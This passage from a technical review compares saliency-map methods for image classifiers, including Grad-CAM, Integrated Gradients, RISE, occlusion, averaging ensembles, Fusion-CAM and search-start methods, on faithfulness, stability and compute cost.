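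The best overall method also varied by network, with SmoothGrad best on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues describe ViT-Base and CLIP as having the same architecture and attribute the difference between them to CLIP's training. CLIP learned from captions rather than class labels, so its gradients may follow the boundaries between image classes less closely. That would not affect occlusion, which doesn't use gradients. But patch size could also explain some of the difference, because the supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-by-16-pixel patches for the ImageNet tests, while this CLIP model uses 32-by-32-pixel patches.

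Occlusion's lead on CLIP also comes from the medical images. On ImageNet it ranked seventh of the eleven methods in the supplement. Its window measured 10 by 10 pixels, and covering so small an area often barely changes a photograph's class score, so a larger window might have done better.

### Which maps beat a random one?

None of the eleven methods was a control map, so we can't tell from these scores how much any of them gained by using the model. Kuturin and colleagues compared seventeen maps with a random one, using a classifier that detects AI-made images in product reviews. In this classifier, a pretrained vision transformer extracts features from each photograph, and a small network trained on those features and some hand-designed pixel statistics produces the "AI-made" score.

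The researchers used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one part, and 60 images made entirely by AI. For each map, they blurred the regions in order of rank and averaged the drop in the detector's score. The map's advantage is this average minus the average drop for a random map on the same image. They counted a map as better than random only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage was above zero.

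Twelve of the seventeen maps passed on the edited photographs, and eight passed on the AI-made images. RISE and occlusion had the largest advantages on the edited photographs (0.177 and 0.176), followed by attention rollout (0.159), but the intervals for these three overlap widely, so their order is uncertain. A central blob and an edge map, neither of which uses the detector, failed on both sets, and the blob did worse than random on the AI-made images.

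Grad-CAM and two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, showed no advantage over choosing regions at random on either set of images. On the AI-made images, Grad-CAM's interval was entirely below zero, meaning that blurring random regions lowered the score more than blurring the regions Grad-CAM ranked highest.

Attention rollout does well on this test even though its map contains nothing about what the detector learned to look for, so a good score doesn't show that a map reflects what the detector learned. Rollout uses only the attention weights of the pretrained transformer, not the part trained to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. Any other classifier built on the same frozen transformer would get the same rollout map, even one that sorted the photographs by colour. The map probably does well because the patches that receive the most attention have the most influence on the features,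 and therefore on any score computed from them. This means it can still show where the detector gets its information.

RISE averages masks weighted by the detector's raw score, which is negative when the detector classifies an image as real. On 195 of the 200 edited photographs, the RISE map had no positive values, so software that displays only positive evidence would show a blank map. The map's ranking of regions still worked in the removal test.

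Kuturin and colleagues also built a map called the region ensemble from three simpler ones:

- a map of how far the score drops when one superpixel is blurred
- a search for a small connected region that accounts for most of the possible drop
- a measure of how much each patch's internal values differ from the average patch.

The ensemble's advantage on the edited photographs was 0.155, compared with 0.135, 0.082 and 0.051 for its parts. It also matched the edited area better than occlusion, with an overlap score of 0.466 against 0.256. But the blob in the middle of the frame had an overlap score almost as high, 0.462, because many of the edits were large and central. In a separate run with an earlier detector, the ensemble clearly beat the blob only on edits covering 1% to 5% of the picture.

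### A different detector and a different filling

On that earlier detector, no map beat the random one on edited photographs. Kuturin and colleagues had recompressed only the AI-made training images, and the detector had learnt to recognise the compression. It classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so most of the maps explained a score that hardly responded to the edit. For the later detector, they applied the same final compression to all the training images. It detected 75 of the 200 edits.

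They conclude that a ranking of saliency methods holds only for the detector it was measured on. This is plausible, but the two results do not contradict each other. On the earlier detector, the interval for occlusion's advantage ran from −0.57 to 0.23, which includes the advantage of 0.176 found on the later one. The earlier test was too imprecise to detect an advantage of that size.

Kuturin and colleagues also varied what replaced the removed regions. On the earlier detector, the region ensemble's advantage was −0.835 with blur and 1.798 with the average colour. The advantages of the ensemble's two maps made by altering the image also changed from negative to positive.

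These reversals could be chance, because every interval included zero and a few images dominated the averages. With the average colour, the map that blurs one superpixel at a time had a mean advantage of 2.359 over the random map, but the median was −0.077 and it did better on only 53 of 120 images. The later detector would have suited this check better, but it was tested only with blur. Occlusion also used blur to make its maps, so that test favoured it.

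### Cost, and the stability results it left out

The table compares the main results. The ImageNet columns give the ViT-Base scores from Kowsar and colleagues, and the number of passes follows from their settings. The detector columns give the results from Kuturin and colleagues for edited photographs. A dash means the comparison did not include that method.

| Method | ImageNet: insertion AUC (higher is better) | ImageNet: max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Passes for one map | Detector: advantage over random | Detector: stability | Detector: seconds per map |
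|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.336 | 1 forward, 1 backward | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.400 | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.006 | no comparable figure | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.404 | 0.256 | 50 forward, 50 backward | 0.119 | no comparable figure | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.406 | 0.897 | 25 forward, 25 backward | 0.128 | no comparable figure | 9.2 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.493 | 0.152 | 125 or 1,250 of each | – | – | – |
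| Attention rollout | – | – | 1 forward | 0.159 | 0.996 | 2.2 |
| Region ensemble | – | – | – | 0.155 | no comparable figure | 12.4 |
| RISE | – | – | – | 0.177 | not measured | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.354 | 0.467 | about 500 forward | 0.176 | not measured | 44.9 |

On the detector, faster methods gave much of the benefit of the slow ones. Attention rollout reached about 90% of RISE's advantage in a seventh of the time, and Integrated Gradients reached about two thirds in a fourteenth. Another method removes one patch's contribution only at the transformer's last step, which avoids rerunning the whole network. It had an advantage of 0.064 in 0.17 seconds and beat the random map on both sets of images. The Grad-CAM variants took about as long, but none of them beat the random map on both sets.

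The times are rough because several workers shared one graphics processor during most of the run. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ran out of memory while sharing it, so Kuturin and colleagues reran them alone, which probably made them faster. Rollout took 2.2 seconds in this run but only 0.5 seconds in the run on the earlier detector, although both detectors used the same transformer.

The stability column gives the rank correlation between the maps for ten photographs before and after compression. Rollout was the most stable method, with a correlation of 0.996. RISE and occlusion, the two methods with the largest advantages, were not tested for stability because of the computation they require.

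At the reported speeds, ten more occlusion maps would have taken only about seven and a half minutes, and ten more RISE maps two and a half. But measuring max-sensitivity on 5,000 images, with ten random changes per image, would require 55,000 occlusion maps, or about a month of computing.

In a separate test on 184 images, Kuturin and colleagues added faint noise to each image and measured how much the ranking of regions changed. For Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the correlation between the old and new rankings was close to zero. Integrated Gradients had beaten the random map in the removal test, so its ranking can evidently be useful for one image and still change almost completely when faint noise is added.

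A 2025 study by Skliarov and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* measured the faithfulness, stability and running time of LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on three convolutional networks and three sets of everyday images. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Image Data*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were the most faithful and among the most stable. The two Grad-CAM methods were the fastest but less faithful, and LIME did poorly on both faithfulness and stability. Kuturin and colleagues add that the study included a random baseline, which several methods beat.

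The study measured faithfulness by deletion AUC alone, which may explain Grad-CAM's low rating. On ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients did far better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.055 against 0.165, where lower is better), but Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.630 against 0.320, where higher is better). Deleting the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients highlights leaves holes all over the picture, which can quickly confuse a classifier. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions, so inserting them restores whole parts of an object, which a classifier can recognise early. A comparison that reports only one of the two tests therefore favours one kind of map.

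### Why do studies disagree about Grad-CAM?

The studies disagree partly because of the type of network used. Kuturin and colleagues point out that a Grad-CAM map on a transformer depends heavily on which layer is chosen and how the class token is treated. Grad-CAM returned a blank map for 7 of their 200 edited photographs. But it can work on transformers. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues masked patches inside the model, and Grad-CAM's ranking of patches clearly beat a random order.

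Stability also differs between convolutional networks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques*, Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) added small random changes to a network's weights and compared the top 10% of pixels in the saliency maps before and after. Grad-CAM was stable on the deep network VGG16 but not on a shallow one, where the average overlap was about 0.06, close to the 0.05 expected for two random sets of that size. LIME had the highest overlap on the shallow network, at only 0.12. As in the retraining tests, the weights changed rather than the image, so some of the change in the maps may be justified.

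The kind of image also matters. ImageNet photographs usually show one object, which Grad-CAM's coarse map can cover well. But traces of AI generation can be a faint texture across the whole image, so the relevant evidence may not form a compact region.

Studies also measure stability differently. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM more stable than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 in their Feature Attribution Stability Suite. On the same network, Kowsar and colleagues found Integrated Gradients more stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.350 compared with 0.575 for Grad-CAM. The suite compares patches, rankings and top pixels, while max-sensitivity adds up the changes in all the values.

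The result of a stability comparison can reverse depending on whether the measure accounts for the overall magnitude of a map's values. Suppose two maps each have 100 regions, and the image changes slightly. Map A has the value 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere, and the 1 moves to another region. Map B has the value 0.5 everywhere, and each value moves up or down by 0.2.

| Map | Length of the change | Length of the original map | Change divided by original |
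|---|---|---|---|
| A, one bright region | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B, spread over the image | 2.00 | 5 | 0.40 |

Map A is more stable if we measure only the change, even though its only bright spot has moved. If we divide each change by the length of the original map, map B is more stable. Kowsar and colleagues' formula for max-sensitivity omits this division, so it can favour sparse maps over broad ones like Grad-CAM's.

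An average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Six of the eleven methods that Kowsar and colleagues compared are versions of Integrated Gradients. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, all six beat Grad-CAM on both deletion and stability, which lowered its rank by six places on each. Guided backpropagation finished ahead of Grad-CAM, with an average rank of 3.83 against 4.50. If the comparison had included the standard version of Integrated Gradients but not the other five, the two would have tied at 2.83 with every method's scores unchanged.

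### Do better scores help people judge a classifier?

A good score on these metrics does not guarantee that a map helps someone understand a classifier. Kares, Speith and colleagues tested this in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025) with 166 people, mostly IT graduates. Each person saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of twelve ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then guessed which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

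| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong guesses about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, but people who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy best. The differences were only two to three percentage points. The three groups trusted the classifier and the maps about equally and were equally satisfied with the explanations, so their opinions would not have shown which maps were more useful.

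The stability results also conflict with the benchmark's. Kares and colleagues found Grad-CAM much more stable than guided backpropagation, while Kowsar and colleagues found it much less stable (0.575 against 0.223). Both used ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs. The disagreement may come partly from averaging over small changes instead of taking the largest one, and partly from differences in how the two studies scaled the maps.

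Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates for classes with a better deletion AUC, but with LIME they made worse estimates for classes with a better insertion AUC. With Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

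This is weak evidence that instability helps. Each metric had only one value per class for each method, so every link rests on twelve values, regardless of how many people took part. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between classes, so a class that was easy to judge for some other reason and happened to have unstable maps could make instability look helpful.

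The study also had no group that saw the photographs without maps. It can show that Grad-CAM maps were somewhat more useful than the other two kinds for this task, but people might have made equally good estimates without a map.

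## What is gained and lost when methods are combined?

Since no saliency method is best on every measure, researchers have tried combining several. The simplest way is to average the finished maps. Another is to use one method's map inside another method, as a mask over the image or a weight on a feature map. A third is to use a quick search to choose the starting point for a slower one. Combining methods often improves the scores, but checks that could be run on the separate maps usually can't be run on a blended one.

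### How much averaging can help

Treat the value that a map gives to a region as the right value plus an error. Suppose $k$ maps have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of these errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\Big).$$

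Averaging four maps whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 leaves 0.44 of the original variance. Adding more maps can't reduce this below 0.25, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the methods share. Closely related methods share more errors. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, for example, enlarge the same grid, so if a cell ends up over the wrong part of the image, both maps are wrong in the same place. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging four maps leaves 0.85 of the variance.

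The formula also assumes that the maps are equally accurate. If two maps have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9, their plain average has an error variance of 2.5, which is higher than that of the better map alone. Giving the better map 90% of the weight reduces the variance to 0.9.

There may also be no single right value. For the classifier that can recognise a face from either eye, occlusion gives each eye a score of 0, while Shapley values give each eye 0.5. Averaging the two gives 0.25, which is neither the effect of covering one eye nor a fair share of the class score.

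### Plain averages

An early test of averaging across methods came from Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. If $T$ is the unknown true map and $\bar M$ the average of $k$ maps, then

$$\lVert \bar M - T\rVert^2 = \frac1k\sum_j \lVert M_j - T\rVert^2 - \frac1k\sum_j \lVert M_j - \bar M\rVert^2.$$

An averaged saliency map is at least as accurate as the individual maps are on average, and the gain equals the disagreement among them. However, it isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than the best individual map.

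Rieger and Hansen averaged the outputs of five fast methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients) on five ImageNet networks. They replaced superpixels in order of rank and measured the area above the falling score curve, so a higher result is better. On ResNet101, the average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. On the other four networks, its lead ranged from 0 to 1.7 points. The best single method was Grad-CAM on three networks, guided backpropagation on one and SmoothGrad on one, so the main benefit of averaging may be that users don't have to know which method suits their network.

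Averaging also made the maps harder to manipulate. On VGG16, an attacker who knew which maps went into the average slightly altered 100 images to make their maps resemble those of other images. The attack still worked to a considerable extent against an average of three maps, raising the correlation with the target map by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods.

Formulas more elaborate than a plain average have added little. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) combined seven maps on ResNet18 using formulas from Bayesian optimisation, a search technique that weighs the expected value of each option against its uncertainty. Here the expected value is a pixel's mean across the maps, and the uncertainty is its standard deviation. The best formula subtracted half the standard deviation from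 the mean, which lowers the scores of pixels on which the methods disagree. It raised the insertion AUC on ImageNet from 0.381 for the plain average to 0.390, while the deletion AUC stayed at 0.030. Several other formulas did worse than the plain average.

The plain average had a better insertion AUC than any of its seven parts, but three of the parts had a better deletion AUC than the average. Mahlau and Nolde also stress that maps need a common scale before averaging. Without one, the map with the largest numbers dominates the result.

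### Weights chosen for each image

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights by measurement. Their method works with any score that is a mean squared error, such as infidelity. For a score $Q$ of this kind and weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to one,

$$Q\Big(\sum_i w_i M_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,Q(M_i) - D, \qquad D \ge 0,$$

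where $D$ measures how much the maps disagree in what they predict. This is the same identity as before, except that the tester can measure $Q$ and doesn't need a true map. Finding the best weights is then a standard problem that software can solve exactly for a given set of measurements.

Decker and colleagues chose weights to improve stability, faithfulness (low infidelity) or both. For each of 500 ImageNet images, they used 50 random alterations to set the weights and 200 new ones to test the result. The table gives the results for ResNet18. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the map under small random changes to the image. Lower is better in both columns, and each column uses a different set of seven methods.

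| Map | Average sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 0.410 | 2.956 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.471 | 2.595 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.427 | 2.729 |

Averaging the methods with equal weights gave worse infidelity than the best individual method on all five networks tested, and worse average sensitivity on four of them. Weights optimised for one property did better on that property than every individual method, and weights chosen for both properties kept most of each gain. The correlation between predicted and actual score changes also rose, from 0.459 for the best individual method to 0.481. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the improvement in faithfulness isn't just an effect of scale.

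Choosing weights for stability alone is risky, because a constant map would get all the weight if it were among the candidates. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on ResNet18 but had failed the original weight test, so the procedure may favour a map for the wrong reason.

The weights also varied greatly from image to image. The optimisation uses the same weights for an image and its altered copies, but explaining an altered copy from scratch would produce new weights. The map could then change more than the optimised score indicates.

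Choosing weights for stability takes more computation than choosing them for faithfulness. Faithfulness requires about 50 extra forward passes, one for each alteration. Stability requires a new map from every method for every altered copy, or 350 extra maps with seven methods. Some of those maps, such as SmoothGrad's, take dozens of passes each.

### Feature maps as masks

*Score-CAM* (2019) masks the image with each feature map of the last convolutional layer. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The classifier then runs on the masked image, and the class score becomes the weight of that feature map. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero. Score-CAM uses these measured scores instead of Grad-CAM's gradients, so saturation is no longer a problem.

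Score-CAM takes one forward pass per feature map, as Jung and Oh (2021) point out in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. That makes 512 passes for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, about as many as for KernelSHAP. Score-CAM maps have the resolution of the chosen feature layer, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes, so 2,048 passes on ResNet-50 still produce only 49 values.

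Anyone can check one of the weights by repeating the forward pass that produced it, but no pass tests the finished map, so the map can count the same region twice. If two feature maps both cover a dog's head, each gets a high weight and the head is counted in both. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines score-based and gradient-based weights, and it also leaves the finished map untested.

### Fusion-CAM

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, merge the finished maps from Grad-CAM and Score-CAM:

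1. Compute a Grad-CAM map and set the lowest 10% of its values to zero.
2. Compute a Score-CAM map. Multiply the image by each map separately, and use the class score of the result, minus that of a black image, as the map's weight. Add the two weighted maps.
3. Give this combined map a weight in the same way, and merge it with the weighted Score-CAM map pixel by pixel.

If the last two maps have the values $L_1$ and $L_2$ at a pixel, and $d$ is the difference between them, the final value is

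$$(1-d)\max(L_1,L_2) + d\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2} = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} + \frac{d(1-d)}{2}.$$

Dekdegue and colleagues intend this step to reinforce pixels on which the maps agree. But where the maps agree exactly, it adds nothing to the plain average, because the maximum equals the average. It adds the most, 0.125, where the maps differ by 0.5. Agreement is also weak evidence here, because the combined map already contains the Score-CAM map.

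The next table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Average drop is the share of the class probability lost when the map is used as a mask (lower is better). Group-CAM is a faster method related to Score-CAM. It masks the image with groups of similar feature maps.

| Method | Average drop | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.3% | 0.612 | 0.182 | 0.03 |
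| Score-CAM | 20.1% | 0.649 | 0.211 | 4.04 |
| Group-CAM | 19.3% | 0.655 | 0.179 | 0.50 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.3% | 0.671 | 0.193 | 4.22 |

Fusion-CAM has the best average drop and insertion AUC, but its deletion AUC is worse than Grad-CAM's. Its insertion AUC minus its deletion AUC is 0.479, compared with 0.476 for Group-CAM, which takes about an eighth of the time. The fusion adds only the Grad-CAM map and four forward passes to Score-CAM, so Score-CAM accounts for nearly all of the computation.

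Fusion-CAM's lead in average drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Broad maps score well on average drop because a map that is bright almost everywhere leaves almost the whole image visible, and Fusion-CAM's final merging step can only raise values above the plain average. Fusion-CAM also sets its weights by masking the image and reading the class score, which is nearly the same measurement as average drop.

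Dekdegue and colleagues describe the combined maps as more robust to noise, but none of their experiments compares maps before and after a change to the image. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM use the same feature maps, so merging them can't correct errors that come from the coarse grid of those feature maps.

### What a blend inherits

A weighted average of methods with fixed weights inherits some of their stability. When the image changes, the average can't change by more than the weighted average of the changes in the individual methods. This guarantee no longer holds if the combined method computes new weights for every image, as Fusion-CAM does, or rescales the result. With fixed weights, the infidelity of the average also can't exceed the weighted average of the individual methods' infidelities, which follows from the identity that Decker and colleagues use.

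Deletion and insertion come with no such guarantee because they depend only on the ranking. Suppose a classifier needs both eyes to recognise a face, and two maps score three regions as follows:

| | Left eye | Nose | Right eye | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Map B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Both saliency maps correctly rank an eye first, and removing it brings the score to zero. Their average ranks the nose first, which the classifier doesn't need, so the average does worse than either map.

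Combining methods rarely preserves their sum rules. Suppose an image has a class score of 0.9, a black image 0.1 and a blurred copy 0.5. A map from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline adds up to 0.8, and a Shapley map with the blurred copy as replacement adds up to 0.4. Their average adds up to 0.6, which matches neither score difference. The average would keep the rule if both methods used the same baseline and the maps weren't rescaled. Rieger and Hansen scaled every map to add up to one, so the total no longer reflects the class score. Applying SmoothGrad's noise to Integrated Gradients keeps a sum rule, because the total is the average score difference over the noisy copies.

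When one method supplies the weights for another, a property of the weights may not hold for the finished map. Jung and Oh weight each feature map by its contribution to the class score, which they calculate with DeepLIFT. These contributions add up to the score. Suppose the values in two feature maps sum to 3 and 4, and the maps contribute 1.5 and −0.8, for a score of 0.7. The weighted map then sums to $1.5 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 4 = 1.3$, which doesn't match the score.

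Guarantees proved for individual explanations still hold after the explanations are combined only in special cases. For example, if two sets of pixels are each provably sufficient for the decision over the same range of changes, their union is also sufficient, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer ways to change the decision. The pixels they share may not be sufficient.

### Giving a search a better start

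When a stage that needs little compute only guides a search, the later stage still tests the model, so users can check the result as before. Gu and colleagues designed two ways to choose a starting set for greedy search or PhaseWin, a faster related method. Both begin with an image divided into 64 superpixels.

CoPAIR sorts these superpixels by position into about 16 larger groups. It shows the classifier each group alone, keeps the best 14, and tries all 91 pairs. It normally picks the best pair, or a single group if the pair adds little. If the score is still very low, it may add one more group.

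TRACE draws 32 random sets of eight superpixels and scores them. It then makes the superpixels that recur in the seven best sets more likely to be drawn and repeats the process, for five rounds in total. The best of the 160 sets becomes the starting point. If 1% of all possible sets are nearly as good as the best one, 160 purely random draws would have an 80% chance of including at least one of them, and the updates should raise that chance.

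Both methods then rank the superpixels inside the chosen set. They keep the shortest part of this ranking that reaches 80% of the set's score and return the other superpixels to the search. Finding a good starting set can save more computation than it uses, because fixing the first eight of 64 regions would save greedy search 968 of its 4,160 passes.

Gu and colleagues tested the starts on CLIP RN101, which has a convolutional image network, and on an ordinary ResNet-101. The results in the table are for correctly classified ImageNet images and include the computation used for the start.

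| Search | CLIP RN101: insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Passes | ResNet-101: insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 0.050 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 0.078 | 1,670 | 0.815 | 0.163 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 0.075 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 |
| Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
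| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 3,390 | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR raised PhaseWin's insertion AUC to the level of greedy search with less than half the computation, but deletion AUC worsened from 0.050 to 0.078. This is probably because both starts score a set only by the classifier's output when nothing else is visible, not by its output when the set is removed. On ResNet-101, the increase in deletion AUC slightly outweighed PhaseWin's insertion gain from CoPAIR, so insertion AUC minus deletion AUC fell from 0.656 to 0.652. As with any greedy search, the insertion gains aren't independent evidence of faithfulness. Gu and colleagues did not measure stability.

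CoPAIR and TRACE both use forward passes on altered images. Using a gradient map as a guide would take much less computation, and the greedy search of Chen and colleagues is a partial precedent because it uses an existing saliency map to form its regions. In a related test, Gu and colleagues optimised a soft mask for each image and turned it into a starting set for greedy search. On 100 images with CLIP ViT-L/14, this gave an insertion AUC of 0.812 to 0.821, compared with 0.839 for greedy search without a starting set and about 0.826 for random starting sets. CoPAIR reached 0.865 and TRACE 0.872. A poor starting set can therefore be worse than none, though a Grad-CAM map might do better than this mask.

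Other searches work from coarse to fine. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* describes h-Shap, which repeatedly divides an image into quadrants. Four quadrants have only 16 subsets, so h-Shap can calculate their exact Shapley values with 16 forward passes before dividing them further. The paper's own method uses differences in the class score to decide which regions to divide, then ranks the unresolved regions with a regression.

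### Drawing a fast map and then testing it

A simpler combination needs no search. The user draws a fast map and tests it on the same image:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map and mark its top regions.
2. Replace these regions and record how far the class score drops.
3. Do the same with 19 other sets of regions, with the same size and shape but in random positions.
4. Reject the map unless its drop is the largest of the 20.

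A map unrelated to the classifier would pass the test about 5% of the time. The procedure takes 21 forward passes and part of a backward pass, compared with thousands of forward passes for RISE. It also lets a doctor check a single patient's map. But if the object is in the centre, a map that always highlights the centre would often pass the test, so one of the comparison sets should be central.

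Trying several fast maps until one passes weakens the test. If five unrelated maps have independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

A test that replaces the marked regions and checks whether the classifier's score drops can reject a correct map. For example, if either eye is enough for the classifier, a map that marks only one eye can fail because the other eye is still visible. A second test that keeps only the marked regions and replaces everything else would reveal the first test's mistake.

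Even a map that passes a removal test may be incomplete. Suppose a ship classifier's score is 0.9, of which the hull contributes 0.5 and the water 0.4, and a fully replaced image scores 0. A map that marks only the hull passes, because removing the hull causes a large drop. The remaining 0.4 shows that the classifier has other evidence, but not where it is. To find the water, we would have to test the rest of the image, which on a 14 by 14 grid could take almost 200 more runs of the classifier.

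Drawing a new fast map after removing the hull might reveal the water sooner, but only if the method can mark it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't mark black pixels, even when repeated. CoPAIR and TRACE are less vulnerable to a poor first guess because they return the regions they pass over to the search.
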